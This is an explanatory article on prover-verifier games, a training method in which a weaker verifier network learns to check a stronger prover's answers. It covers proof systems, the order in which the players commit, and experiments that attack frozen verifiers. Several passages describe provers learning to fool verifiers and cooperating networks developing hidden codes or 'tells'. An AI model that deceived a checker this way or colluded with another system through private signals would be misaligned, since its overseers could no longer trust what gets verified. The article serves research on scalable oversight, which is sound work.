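# Prover-verifier games: training AI systems to give answers that a weaker judge can check

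## What is a prover-verifier game?

A prover-verifier game is a method of training two AI systems together, one that argues for answers and one that judges them. It addresses cases where a user must decide whether to accept an AI system's answer that they could not have found themselves, which become more common as AI systems improve. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a powerful system that writes code for difficult tasks in a way that nobody can easily follow. A weaker system that people trust has to judge whether the code meets its specification. The weaker system could not have written the code, but it might be able to check it if given the right kind of supporting message.

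A message can make a wrong answer convincing. A system that can explain why a correct program works may well be able to explain away a bug too. The judge therefore needs a way of reading messages so that only correct answers can convince it, and the game is an attempt to produce one by training.

Arithmetic gives a simple example of such a way of reading. Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is composite, meaning that some whole number other than 1 and 8,633 divides it. Someone trying the primes in order by hand would fail twenty-three times before reaching 89. But if a second party, the *prover*, sends the message "89", the recipient, the *verifier*, can divide 8,633 by 89, get 97 with no remainder, and know that the answer is yes. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover found 89 or whether the prover is honest.

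The number 8,641 is prime. A prover trying to get a "yes" here too can send any number, but only 1 and 8,641 divide it evenly; 89, for example, leaves a remainder of 8. The checking rule has to exclude 1 and 8,641 explicitly, as the procedure in Martin's *NP-completeness* does. Without that exclusion, a prover could send "1" every time and get every prime accepted as composite, even if the verifier applied the rule honestly.

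### Proofs as an exchange between two parties

"Is this number composite?" is a *decision problem*: a yes-or-no question about every member of some class of objects. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that compares how hard such problems are, calls a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For numbers, length means the count of digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts this with trial division, whose work in its simplest form doubles with every binary digit added. (Computers can in fact tell efficiently whether a number is prime, by a method published in 2004. Finding the divisors of a large composite number is the part for which nobody has published an efficient method on ordinary computers.)

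NP is, roughly, the class of decision problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that an efficient procedure can check. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. A formula with thirty variables has more than a billion possible settings, but a prover who knows one that works can send it to the verifier, who substitutes it into the formula and checks the result. If no setting works, nobody knows a way to prove it that is always both short and easy to check, and most theorists believe that none exists.

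Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described NP in terms of a prover that creates a string and a verifier that checks it. They said an efficient way of proving theorems should make it possible to prove a true theorem, impossible to prove a false one, and quick to check a proof, however long it took to find. They then loosened the format to allow *interactive proofs*, in which the verifier may toss coins, send questions and accept a very small chance of error.

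One of their examples can be illustrated with remainders after division by 7. The squares of the numbers from 1 to 6 leave only the remainders 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims that 3 is not the remainder of any square. The verifier secretly picks one of these numbers, squares it, tosses a coin, and on heads multiplies the result by 3. It sends the prover the remainder and asks which way the coin fell. Plain squares leave 1, 2 or 4 and tripled ones leave 3, 5 or 6, so a capable prover can always tell. If the prover instead made the same claim about 2, it would be false, because 3 squared leaves 2. The verifier would then double the square on heads, and the remainder would be 1, 2 or 4 whichever way the coin fell. The prover could only guess, and would answer twenty such challenges correctly about once in a million attempts. The verifier can list the squares itself when dividing by 7,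 but it could not do so for a number hundreds of digits long.

Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, points out that NP is the special case of interactive proofs in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier uses no randomness. Longer exchanges can probably settle more problems, but the original prover-verifier game uses a single message.

Two properties make any of these arrangements a proof system.

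- *Completeness*: when the correct answer is "yes", some prover can get the verifier to accept.
- *Soundness*: when the correct answer is "no", no prover can get the verifier to accept.

Completeness requires only that one good prover exist, but soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including those nobody has built yet. Goldreich ties this to the distrust that underlies any proof system, since a verifier that trusted the prover would need no proof. The verifier itself is trusted only to follow its own procedure.

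Neither property has to hold perfectly. Hammond and Adam-Day call a protocol *valid* if its worst-case completeness error (the chance of rejecting a true case, even with the right prover) and its worst-case soundness error (the chance that the most persuasive prover gets a false case accepted) add up to less than one. A verifier that ignored both the case and the prover and accepted 70 percent of the time would have a completeness error of 0.3 and a soundness error of 0.7. These sum to exactly one, as they would for any other fixed acceptance rate. If the sum is below one, true cases are more likely to be accepted than false ones, no matter which prover argues for the false ones.

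### The game and its two losses

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned this idea into a training method. The prover, a neural network, reads an input x, such as a number or an image, and produces a message z. The verifier, a less capable network, reads both x and z and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The round then ends, with no questions or second message.

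Each network has a *loss*, a penalty that training lowers by adjusting the network's weights:

verifier's loss = −log p(correct answer | x, z)

prover's loss = −log p("yes" | x, z)

Here p(… | x, z) is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer after seeing the input and the message. The negative logarithm is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. Training works on the average of each loss over many inputs. The correct answer appears only in the verifier's formula. The prover pays the same penalty for a failed "yes" whether "yes" was true or false. (In the general version the prover can defend any one of several answers. For a yes-or-no problem Anil and colleagues have it always argue for "yes".)

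A few values, with natural logarithms, show what follows.

| Probability the verifier gives to "yes" | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss if the truth is "yes" | Verifier's loss if the truth is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

When the truth is "yes", the two players have the same loss, so whatever helps the verifier reach the right answer helps the prover equally. On 8,633, the prover does best by sending the factor 89, and the verifier does best by using it. When the truth is "no", every gain for one player is a loss for the other. On 8,641, the prover gains from any message that raises the verifier's probability of "yes" even slightly, and the verifier gains by not letting the message raise it.

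For the verifier to learn a checking rule, the prover's reward must match the verifier's on some inputs and conflict with it on others. If the designers rewarded the prover for correct answers on every input, the pair could settle on a private code, such as "2" for composite and "3" for prime, and the verifier would simply repeat the prover's opinion. Accuracy in training would be perfect, but a dishonest prover could get any number accepted by sending "2". This code cannot last in the game of Anil and colleagues, because their prover is rewarded for a "yes" on primes too and would send "2" for those as well. If the prover gained only from the verifier's mistakes, the verifier would gain nothing by reading its messages. The verifier benefits from reading them in this game because the prover also gains when it helps the verifier reach a correct "yes".

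Anil and colleagues prefer the logarithm because of how it behaves in training, though they allow that other functions of a similar shape could replace it. With the logarithm, the training signal to the verifier's output scores fades only as the probability of the answer a player wants approaches 1. The prover never reaches that point against a sound verifier when the correct answer is no, so training keeps favouring any message that might fool the verifier, and the verifier keeps facing new attempts.

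The paper restates completeness and soundness as recall and precision, two standard measures in machine learning. *Recall* is the share of true yes-cases to which the verifier answers "yes". *Precision* is the share of its "yes" answers that are right. Suppose a verifier is given sixty composite numbers and forty primes, and answers "yes, composite" only after checking by division that the prover has supplied a real divisor. If the prover finds divisors for only forty-five of the composites, recall is 75 percent and precision is 100 percent. A prover that finds divisors for all sixty raises recall to 100 percent. A malicious prover can lower recall by sending false divisors, but it cannot get the verifier to accept a prime. A verifier that answered "yes" to everything would have 100 percent recall and 60 percent precision.

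Hence the two aims that Anil and colleagues set for the verifier: the *possibility* of perfect recall, because a good enough prover must exist, and the *guarantee* of perfect precision, because it must hold with any prover whatever. Written out, with f(x) for the correct answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), p(x) for the message that prover p sends and v for the verifier's rule, the aims are:

- for some prover p, v(x, p(x)) = f(x) on every input x;
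- for every prover p and every input x, if v(x, p(x)) = 1 then f(x) = 1.

Users of such a system can rely on a "yes" from a sound verifier, but a "no" may mean either that the answer is no or only that this prover failed to make the case. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's definition has the same asymmetry, because it requires a proof only when the answer is yes.

### A protocol that nobody writes down

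In the composite-number example, a person wrote the rule "divide, and exclude 1 and the number itself", and reasoning shows that no message can defeat it. In every classical proof system, a designer supplies the verifier's procedure and an argument for its soundness. In a prover-verifier game, nobody tells the verifier to divide or tells the prover that divisors would make good messages. The verifier learns from examples with known correct answers, the prover learns from the verifier's reactions, and any agreement about what messages mean and how to check them has to emerge from training.

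Prover-verifier games are appealing because many questions people care about have no checking procedure that anyone could write down. In their programming example, Hammond and Adam-Day assume that it is impractical or impossible to turn the specification into something standard verification software could handle. They say the game is worth playing when the verifier cannot solve the problem alone, the prover can, and the two have at least partly different interests. Designers can make the verifier weaker by using a small network or by letting it see only part of the input. Anil and colleagues argue that hard enough problems require little of this, since it is easy to find a network that can check a solution to a large search problem but cannot do the search.

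The theory in the 2021 paper assumes that a complete and sound rule exists among those the verifier could learn, but nothing in the training guarantees that the verifier has learned it. Anil and colleagues hope that the resulting protocol, though it may fall short of mathematical soundness, will still make the verifier more reliable than it would be unaided. Training also usually optimises average loss, whereas soundness requires the verifier to hold up on every input. A verifier that a clever prover can fool on one input in ten thousand has an excellent average loss, but it is not sound in the strict sense, and a prover that could steer people towards that input could exploit the error. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore distinguish lowering the average loss from lowering the worst-case loss, and would prefer the latter wherever safety is at stake.

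Since no one writes the protocol, the result depends on where training settles, and game theory has two main concepts for that. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the other, the follower, will see it and respond as well as it can.

Two colleagues choosing where to have lunch can illustrate both Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. One prefers noodles and the other pizza. Each values a shared lunch at their favourite place at 3, a shared lunch at the other place at 2, and a lunch alone at 0. If both go for noodles, neither gains by switching to pizza alone, so that is a Nash equilibrium. Both going for pizza is also one, and the definition does not determine which of the two will happen. Suppose instead that the noodle-lover books a table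 first and announces it, expecting the pizza-lover to come along because that is the pizza-lover's best reply. Noodles are then the Stackelberg outcome. If the pizza-lover books first, the outcome is pizza, even though neither colleague's preferences have changed.

In the prover-verifier game, a strategy is a network's complete set of weights, which determines its behaviour on every input. A pair of prover and verifier weights (w_p, w_v) is a Nash equilibrium if w_p minimises the prover's loss given w_v, and w_v minimises the verifier's loss given w_p. In a *verifier-leading* Stackelberg equilibrium, the prover plays its best reply r(w_v) to the verifier's weights, and the verifier chooses w_v to minimise its own loss against that reply. The verifier's loss is therefore measured against the most persuasive prover that its decision rule allows.

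A verifier leads by committing in advance to how it will treat every possible message, much as a tax office publishes which receipts it accepts before anyone files a return. The prover then learns what messages to write given that rule. The prover still sends its message before the verifier decides. Anil and colleagues proved that whether an equilibrium of the game is guaranteed to be a working protocol depends on the order in which the players commit.

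## Which player must commit to a strategy first?

A player in this game commits to a strategy by fixing its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game, which differ in the order the players commit and in when the *problem instance* appears. A problem instance is a particular input together with its correct answer, such as 8,641 and "no". If the players commit simultaneously, the instance can appear before or after they do. If either the prover or the verifier commits first, the instance can appear before both commit, between the two commitments, or after both.

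Ideally, every complete and sound protocol would be an equilibrium of the game, and the game would have no other equilibria. Anil and colleagues find that two of the eight games meet both conditions and a third meets only one.

| Order of events | Verdict | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols | Nothing |
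| Both players together, instance | Complete and sound protocols are equilibria, but so are some useless arrangements | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No guarantee | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No guarantee | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No guarantee | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No guarantee | Trivial verifier |
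| Instance, both players together | No guarantee | Trivial verifier |

### What the theorems assume

The positive results hold for what Anil and colleagues call an *abstract decision problem*. Each input has one correct answer, yes or no, and the prover's strategy assigns one message to each input. The verifier has a set of rules, each of which maps an input and a message to a definite yes or no, and its strategy is a weighted mixture of these rules. If the rules that output "yes" for a given input and message have a combined weight of 0.7, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. To model a verifier with limited computing power, the set could contain every rule that a logic circuit below a certain size can compute. Either player may also choose a constant strategy, such as sending the same message every time.

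The strongest assumption is that the verifier has a perfect rule available, meaning one that is complete and sound with no chance of error. For composite numbers, one such rule is to accept a proposed factor only if it divides the number and is neither 1 nor the number itself. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that equilibria may not correspond to working protocols if even the best available verifier sometimes errs.

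### A verifier that already has the answer

In four of the eight games, the verifier fixes its weights after seeing the instance. If the instance is 8,633, it can choose the constant strategy "yes", and if it is 8,641, "no". Its loss is then zero, whatever the prover sends. Anil and colleagues call this the *trivial verifier*. Its weights are useless for the next number because they contain only the answer for this one.

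A verifier that actually did the division would also have zero loss on 8,633. Strictly, it would tie with the verifier that always gives the same answer, and both would be equilibria, though Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity that equilibria are unique. The game still doesn't favour dividing over memorising. The practical remedy is to train one set of weights on many different problems, so that no constant answer fits them all.

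### When the prover commits first

Suppose the prover commits to a strategy before the verifier does, and the verifier must fix its weights without knowing the instance. Anil and colleagues analyse this case using the *binary erasure channel*, a problem small enough to solve by hand. The name comes from information theory, where it describes a communication line that delivers each bit either intact or as a blank.

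The input is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer is "yes" if the bit is 1 and "no" if it is 0. The verifier cannot see the bit and must rely on the prover's message. The prover can always send a blank, but it can send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0. A "1" therefore proves that the correct answer is "yes".

If the prover commits to sending blanks every time, the verifier learns nothing. Its best policy is to give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 on yes-cases and no-cases alike. (Anil and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which make the same loss exactly 1.)

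If the prover instead commits to proving half of the yes-cases, its loss is higher than if it reveals nothing. In 400 rounds with 200 yes-cases, it sends "1" in 100 rounds, where the verifier is certain of "yes" and the prover's loss is zero. It sends a blank in the other 300 rounds, of which only 100 are yes-cases. The verifier can see the prover's policy, so it gives "yes" a probability of one third after a blank. The prover's loss on each of these rounds is −ln(1/3) = 1.099, and its average loss over all 400 rounds is 0.824.

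| Share of yes-cases the prover proves | Verifier's probability of "yes" after a blank | Prover's loss | Verifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A quarter | 0.43 | 0.741 | 0.598 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.824 | 0.477 |
| Three quarters | 0.20 | 1.006 | 0.313 |
| All | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

Each proof helps the verifier and makes a blank from the prover stronger evidence of "no". The prover cannot offset this by sending "0" in some of the no-cases, because a "0" makes the verifier certain of "no" and gives the prover an infinite loss.

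However much the prover reveals, the verifier's probability of "yes" must average 0.5 over all rounds, because half the cases are yes-cases and the verifier makes correct use of what it learns. In the example above, the probability is 1 in a quarter of the rounds and one third in the rest, which averages 0.5. Disclosure can only spread the probabilities around this average, and this lowers the prover's average payoff because the logarithm drops more when the probability falls than it gains when the probability rises by the same amount. In economics, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who commits in advance to what it will disclose does best by disclosing nothing if its payoff is *concave* in the receiver's belief, which means that each further gain in belief is worth less than the one before.

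Anil and colleagues call this failure *flood-the-zone*, after the political tactic of putting out so much noise that the public can't tell what is true. They use the erasure channel as a counterexample to prove that being an equilibrium of a prover-first game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to work. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that prover-first games fail on every problem.

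The prover's complete silence results from the logarithmic loss. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty of every hundred defendants are guilty. The judge acquits everybody if there is no evidence, and convicts thirty if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can get sixty convictions by committing to an investigation that points to guilt for all thirty guilty defendants and for thirty of the seventy innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, but convicts all sixty because each is as likely to be guilty as not. Similarly, a prover that wanted the judge to give a plain yes as often as possible would disclose something if it committed first, but half the yeses in this example would be wrong, so a different loss would not by itself make it safe to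 let the prover lead.

### When the verifier commits first

When the verifier leads in the erasure channel, the obvious rule for it to commit to is certainty of "yes" after a "1" and certainty of "no" after anything else. But the prover's loss would then be infinite on every no-case, so its average loss would be infinite whatever it did on yes-cases. In their analysis of training, Anil and colleagues use *label smoothing*, an adjustment to the loss that keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. If the verifier's probabilities must stay between 0.05 and 0.95, its rule becomes a 0.95 probability of "yes" after a "1" and 0.05 after a blank or a "0".

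On a yes-case, the prover's loss is 0.05 if it sends the proof and 3.00 if it sends a blank. On a no-case, its loss is 3.00 whatever it sends. The prover's best reply is therefore to send the proof on every yes-case.

The next table compares this with the game that the prover leads, now with the same limits on the verifier's probabilities in both. (The limits reduce the loss from proving half the yes-cases from 0.82 to 0.80.)

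| Prover's strategy | Prover's loss if it leads and the verifier adjusts | Prover's loss if the verifier leads with the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prove no yes-cases | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Prove half of them | 0.80 | 2.26 |
| Prove all of them | 1.52 | 1.52 |

A prover that is completely honest on yes-cases has a loss of 1.52 in both games, but its loss from staying silent differs. A verifier that responds as well as it can to a silent prover gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, while one that has committed in advance keeps that probability at 0.05.

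No other rule would give the verifier a lower loss. If the verifier gave blanks a probability of 0.5, the prover would still prove the yes-cases, because 0.95 is better for it than 0.5, but the verifier's loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.37 because the no-cases would also get 0.5. If the verifier gave blanks 0.95, the prover would have no reason to prove anything, and the verifier's loss would be 1.52.

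Anil and colleagues proved that, for any abstract decision problem, if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the instance appears only afterward, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

Every such protocol is an equilibrium, in which the verifier uses the perfect rule and the prover supplies the right proofs. The verifier's loss is already zero, so it can't gain by switching to another rule. The prover can't gain by changing its strategy either, because it already gets a "yes" on every yes-case and soundness prevents it from getting one on a no-case.

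The other half of the theorem says that there are no other equilibria. Suppose the verifier puts some weight on a flawed rule. If the rule is incomplete, it rejects some yes-case whatever the prover sends. If it is unsound, some message makes it accept a no-case, and a prover playing its best reply will look for such messages. Either way, the verifier's loss is above zero. A verifier that leads would not choose this mixture, because it could move all its weight to the perfect rule. The prover would then reply with correct proofs, and the verifier's loss would fall to zero. This step relies on the prover changing its reply. If the prover's behaviour stayed the same, switching to the perfect rule might gain the verifier nothing, because the prover might not be sending correct proofs.

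The theorem holds whether or not the prover sees the instance before fixing its weights. A prover that sees the instance first can tailor its whole strategy to it, but a sound verifier rejects every message when the correct answer is no, however the prover chose that message.

A verifier can satisfy the theorem and still reject some good proofs. In the composite-number game, a verifier that accepted 89 as a divisor of 8,633 but rejected 97 would satisfy it, as long as the prover could send 89. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a game in which the underlying solution may be wrong even at equilibrium, and notes that its verifier need not be a perfect classifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved a verifier-first theorem under looser assumptions about the players' losses, for the game they used with language models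 in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

Other games between a strong and a weak player can call for the opposite order. In the theorems of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a prover called Alice commits first and an estimator called Bob second. An Alice who always answers correctly wins against every possible Bob, so she can safely commit before knowing which one she will face. The paper's method of constructing a suitable Bob works only against an Alice who has already committed.

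### When they commit together

If the players commit simultaneously and the instance appears afterwards, the relevant concept is Nash equilibrium. Complete and sound protocols are Nash equilibria because neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Every verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of the game is therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

That is not true of games in general, because a leader can sometimes do better by changing its strategy once the other player has responded. The silent prover in the erasure channel is an example. Once the verifier has settled on 0.95 after a "1" and 0.5 after a blank, the prover would do better by sending proofs on the yes-cases. A leading verifier with a perfect rule can't do better by switching, because its loss is already as low as possible.

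Simultaneous play also has some useless Nash equilibria. Suppose the prover always sends a blank message and the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 whatever it receives. The prover gains nothing by sending proofs because the verifier would ignore them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading messages that are all the same. Similarly, if the task is to decide whether a number is composite, the prover could send random digits while the verifier guesses from the input alone. Anil and colleagues call this the *coordination problem*, since neither player can adopt a protocol by itself.

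In the erasure channel, only the verifier would want to coordinate, because the prover's loss is 0.69 in the useless equilibrium and 1.52 in the good one. The name doesn't fit this case, since it suggests that both players would be better off if they could agree.

The useless equilibrium is avoidable because it is fragile. If the prover sends even a few proofs, for instance because its weights start out random, the verifier gains by trusting them. The prover then gains on yes-cases by sending more. As it does, the remaining blanks come increasingly from no-cases, so the verifier trusts them less, which gives the prover still more reason to send proofs. Economists call this *unraveling*, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) describes it as a canonical prediction of games in which a sender chooses what evidence to disclose. For example, a used-car dealer with a clean inspection report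 shows it, so buyers assume the worst of a dealer who shows nothing.

Anil and colleagues help start this process in two ways during training. They often update the verifier several times for each prover update, so that the verifier is less likely to ignore the prover's messages early on. They also train the prover to solve the problem before the game begins, so that its first messages probably contain something related to the correct answer.

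### Can training find the good equilibrium?

The theorems so far describe equilibria the players could reach, but training might not lead to them. Anil and colleagues therefore analysed *gradient descent*, the standard training method, on the erasure channel. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each player's parameters by a small step in the direction that most reduces that player's loss. Here the parameters are the probabilities that the prover sends each message and that the verifier answers "yes" to it.

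When both players learn simultaneously, training provably reaches the good protocol, in which the prover sends "1" on every yes-case and the verifier's probability of "yes" is near 1 after a "1" and near 0 after anything else. The proof requires that the prover initially has some chance of sending each permitted message, so training can't start in the useless equilibrium. It also uses label smoothing and assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

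Suppose the prover starts by sending a blank half the time and the truth the other half, in both yes-cases and no-cases. With the limits used above, the verifier quickly learns to give "yes" a probability of 0.95 after a "1", 0.05 after a "0" and 0.5 after a blank. The prover's gradient then favours "1" over a blank on yes-cases and a blank over "0" on no-cases. By the time the prover sends "1" on 90 percent of yes-cases and "0" on only 10 percent of no-cases, the verifier's probability of "yes" after a blank has fallen to 0.14. This increases the advantage of sending a proof over a blank on yes-cases, and the prover continues until it proves every one.

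Anil and colleagues proved that if the prover leads, gradient descent instead ends with the prover sending only blanks, whatever the learning rates. The prover's loss has the same formula whether or not it leads, but when it leads, its gradient also accounts for how the verifier will respond.

For example, suppose the prover proves half the yes-cases and admits none of the no-cases, so the verifier's probability is 0.95 after a "1" and 0.35 after a blank. If the prover proves one percentage point more of the yes-cases, it gains 0.0050 directly, because the verifier gives those cases 0.95 instead of 0.35. But the verifier then lowers its probability after a blank, and the prover loses about 0.0086 as a result. In simultaneous play the prover's gradient includes only the gain, so it sends more proofs, whereas a leading prover sends fewer because its gradient includes both the gain and the loss.

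The prover always loses more than it gains by proving a larger share of yes-cases. Let r be the verifier's probability of "yes" after a "1" divided by its probability after a blank, here 0.95/0.35 = 2.71. For each unit increase in that share, the prover gains ½ ln r directly and loses ½(r − 1) through the blanks. The loss is larger because r − 1 exceeds ln r for any r above 1.

These two results leave it somewhat unclear which network leads when two train side by side. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) studied decision-makers facing people who try to influence the decision, and argued that whichever side adapts more slowly is in effect the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers adapt to it, and the filter leads. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the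 spammers lead, because they have to choose emails that will do well against the retrained filter.

By this reasoning, the fast verifier in the proof for simultaneous play should be the follower, and the slow prover should lead and fall silent. The prover doesn't fall silent, because its gradient is computed with the verifier's current rule held fixed, even though the verifier is about to change it. The good outcome thus depends on the prover's training ignoring the verifier's next adjustment. If the designers measured the prover's success only after the verifier had readjusted, the prover would learn from the consequences that favor silence, and the result for prover-first play would be more relevant.

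A more direct approach is to train the verifier as leader. Hammond and Adam-Day say the standard method is to update the prover faster than the verifier and to add a term to the verifier's update for how the prover will respond. Calculating that term exactly involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover, which means a trillion entries for a prover with a million weights. Some approximations need less computation, but Hammond and Adam-Day note that one prominent version may fail to converge.

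Anil and colleagues report a weaker result for verifier-first play on the erasure channel. They say that training converges to the good protocol if it starts close enough, but the paper doesn't include a proof.

None of the convergence results extends to large networks. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and they aim for an approximate, local one. The erasure channel is also easier than a real task because its rules prevent the prover from sending "1" on a no-case, so the verifier only has to learn what the message means. With composite numbers, the prover can send any number, so the verifier has to learn to divide before it can tell a proof from a fake. The convergence theorem shows that two players can learn to use a proof that the prover can't forge, but it leaves open whether a verifier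 can learn to detect forgeries.

The verifier-first theorem also does not cover approximate equilibria, which matter in practice because training rarely reaches an exact one. It relies on an average loss of exactly zero, and a verifier whose loss is only close to zero can still be unsound. Anil and colleagues say that more work is needed on how the players behave near an equilibrium, and warn that systems deployed before reaching one could behave unexpectedly.

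In its experiments, *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* trains for a Nash equilibrium, which takes less computation to find, and then checks whether it is also a verifier-leading equilibrium. It does this by freezing the verifier and continuing to train the prover to fool it.

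## Can a stronger prover fool the trained verifier?

A verifier can score well throughout training without learning to check anything. Suppose the prover in the composite-number game sends long numbers when the answer is "yes" and short ones when it is "no". The verifier could get every answer right from the length of the message, without ever dividing. Anil and colleagues call such a feature a *tell*, as in poker. A prover without this habit could get the verifier to accept any prime as composite by sending a long number.

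Hidden signals arise easily when two networks share a goal. In *selective rationalization*, one network selects a small part of an input and another has to classify the input from that part alone. The selected part is meant to explain the answer. But as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out, the pair can settle on a code instead, such as selecting a full stop in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case, in which a pair of networks classified handwritten digits with 96 percent accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel reveals very little about a digit, but the selector had worked out the digit itself and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose.

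Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trained a network to classify beer reviews from a randomly selected tenth of each text. It reached about 95 percent accuracy in training, but this accuracy did not carry over to new reviews. A network trained on full reviews got only about 58 percent from the same snippets, so the snippets contained little of the reviewers' opinions. The researchers also trained an attacker to select text that would reverse a cooperatively trained classifier's answer, and the attacker succeeded at a high rate.

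Training against an opponent can stop a classifier from relying on features that are present whichever answer is right. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. A cooperative selector could show the classifier a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and the classifier would always be right. An opponent could then show it the sky above a boat and get the answer "island". Once this happens often enough, the classifier stops treating sky as evidence, and the cooperative selector has to show part of the island.

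In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover works against the verifier whenever the correct answer is "no". It therefore gains by removing any pattern in its messages that gives this answer away, but it may be slow to do so, and the verifier may find another pattern in the meantime. High accuracy in training could mean that the verifier checks proofs, or that it keeps finding new patterns in this particular prover's messages.

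### Freezing the verifier

To tell these apart, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier's weights and attacked it in two ways. One attack trained the prover for another 500 steps. The other started from the prover's message for a given input and adjusted the message directly to raise the verifier's score for "yes". It used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates how a function curves from its recent steps, and ran for at most 300 steps.

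A frozen verifier can't learn a new signal when the prover stops giving the old one. If it had relied on message length, the prover would learn to send long numbers for primes too, and the verifier would accept them, whereas a verifier that checks by dividing would be unaffected.

Optimising messages directly can reveal weaknesses that further training of the prover misses. A prover network uses one set of weights for many inputs, so it may never learn a trick that works on only a few. Direct optimisation searches separately for each input, so it simulates a more capable prover than the one being trained.

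The two attacks correspond to the two verifier-first games that the theorem covers. In further training, the prover fixes its strategy before it sees the instance, whereas in direct optimisation it sees the instance first. If the prover's best reply still can't cause any errors, the verifier could not have done better with a different rule, so the Nash equilibrium that training reached is also a verifier-first equilibrium.

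The test must measure both recall and *specificity*, the share of no-cases that the verifier rejects, because a verifier that always answers "no" can't be fooled but has zero recall. A single prover can demonstrate high recall. But soundness concerns every prover, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also stresses, so a measured specificity is only as informative as the attack used to test it.

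### The erasure channel with sixteen messages

The first experiment used the binary erasure channel, but Anil and colleagues replaced the single blank with fourteen tokens that the prover could send whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". The "1" and "0" remained restricted. Both players were small networks, and the verifier was updated five times for each update of the prover. The verifier soon learned that "0" meant "no", and after about 400 iterations it had learned the intended protocol, which is to answer "yes" only to a "1".

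For comparison, the researchers trained another verifier with a fully cooperative prover, whose reward always matched the verifier's. They attacked both verifiers the same way, and later repeated the comparison on a visual task called FindThePlus.

| Task and attack | Game-trained verifier: recall | Game-trained verifier: specificity | Cooperatively trained verifier: recall | Cooperatively trained verifier: specificity |
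|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel, further training of the prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, further training of the prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

(The paper heads the specificity columns "precision", although its captions mention specificity. Half the cases were yes-cases, so even a verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5. The zeros therefore only make sense as specificity. The game-trained verifiers' precision would be the same as their specificity to two decimal places.)

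Under attack, the cooperatively trained verifier accepted every no-case, so it was no more accurate than a coin toss. Because a prover can't send "1" on a no-case, this verifier must have accepted some other token, as expected if the cooperative pair had developed a private code.

The researchers continued training until the frozen, game-trained verifier's scores reached 1, so the experiment shows that training can produce a sound verifier but doesn't measure how reliably it does so. An undiscovered false proof is unlikely, though, because the task has only sixteen possible messages, and anyone could test the frozen verifier completely by giving it each one in turn.

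### Finding a blue plus

FindThePlus has many more possible inputs. Each is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels containing exactly one plus sign, three pixels wide and three high, in either red or blue. The prover receives the whole image and sends a list of 32 numbers, which is always meant to convince the verifier that the plus is blue.

The verifier uses these numbers to position four movable windows on the image. Each window turns the message into a horizontal and a vertical shift and magnifies the image by a factor of two. A linear classifier then makes the decision by multiplying each pixel in the windows by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Because the weights are fixed, the classifier works best if a blue plus always appears at the same place in a window. The plus can be centred at any of 64 positions in the image, so the verifier benefits from a prover that can direct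 it to the right one.

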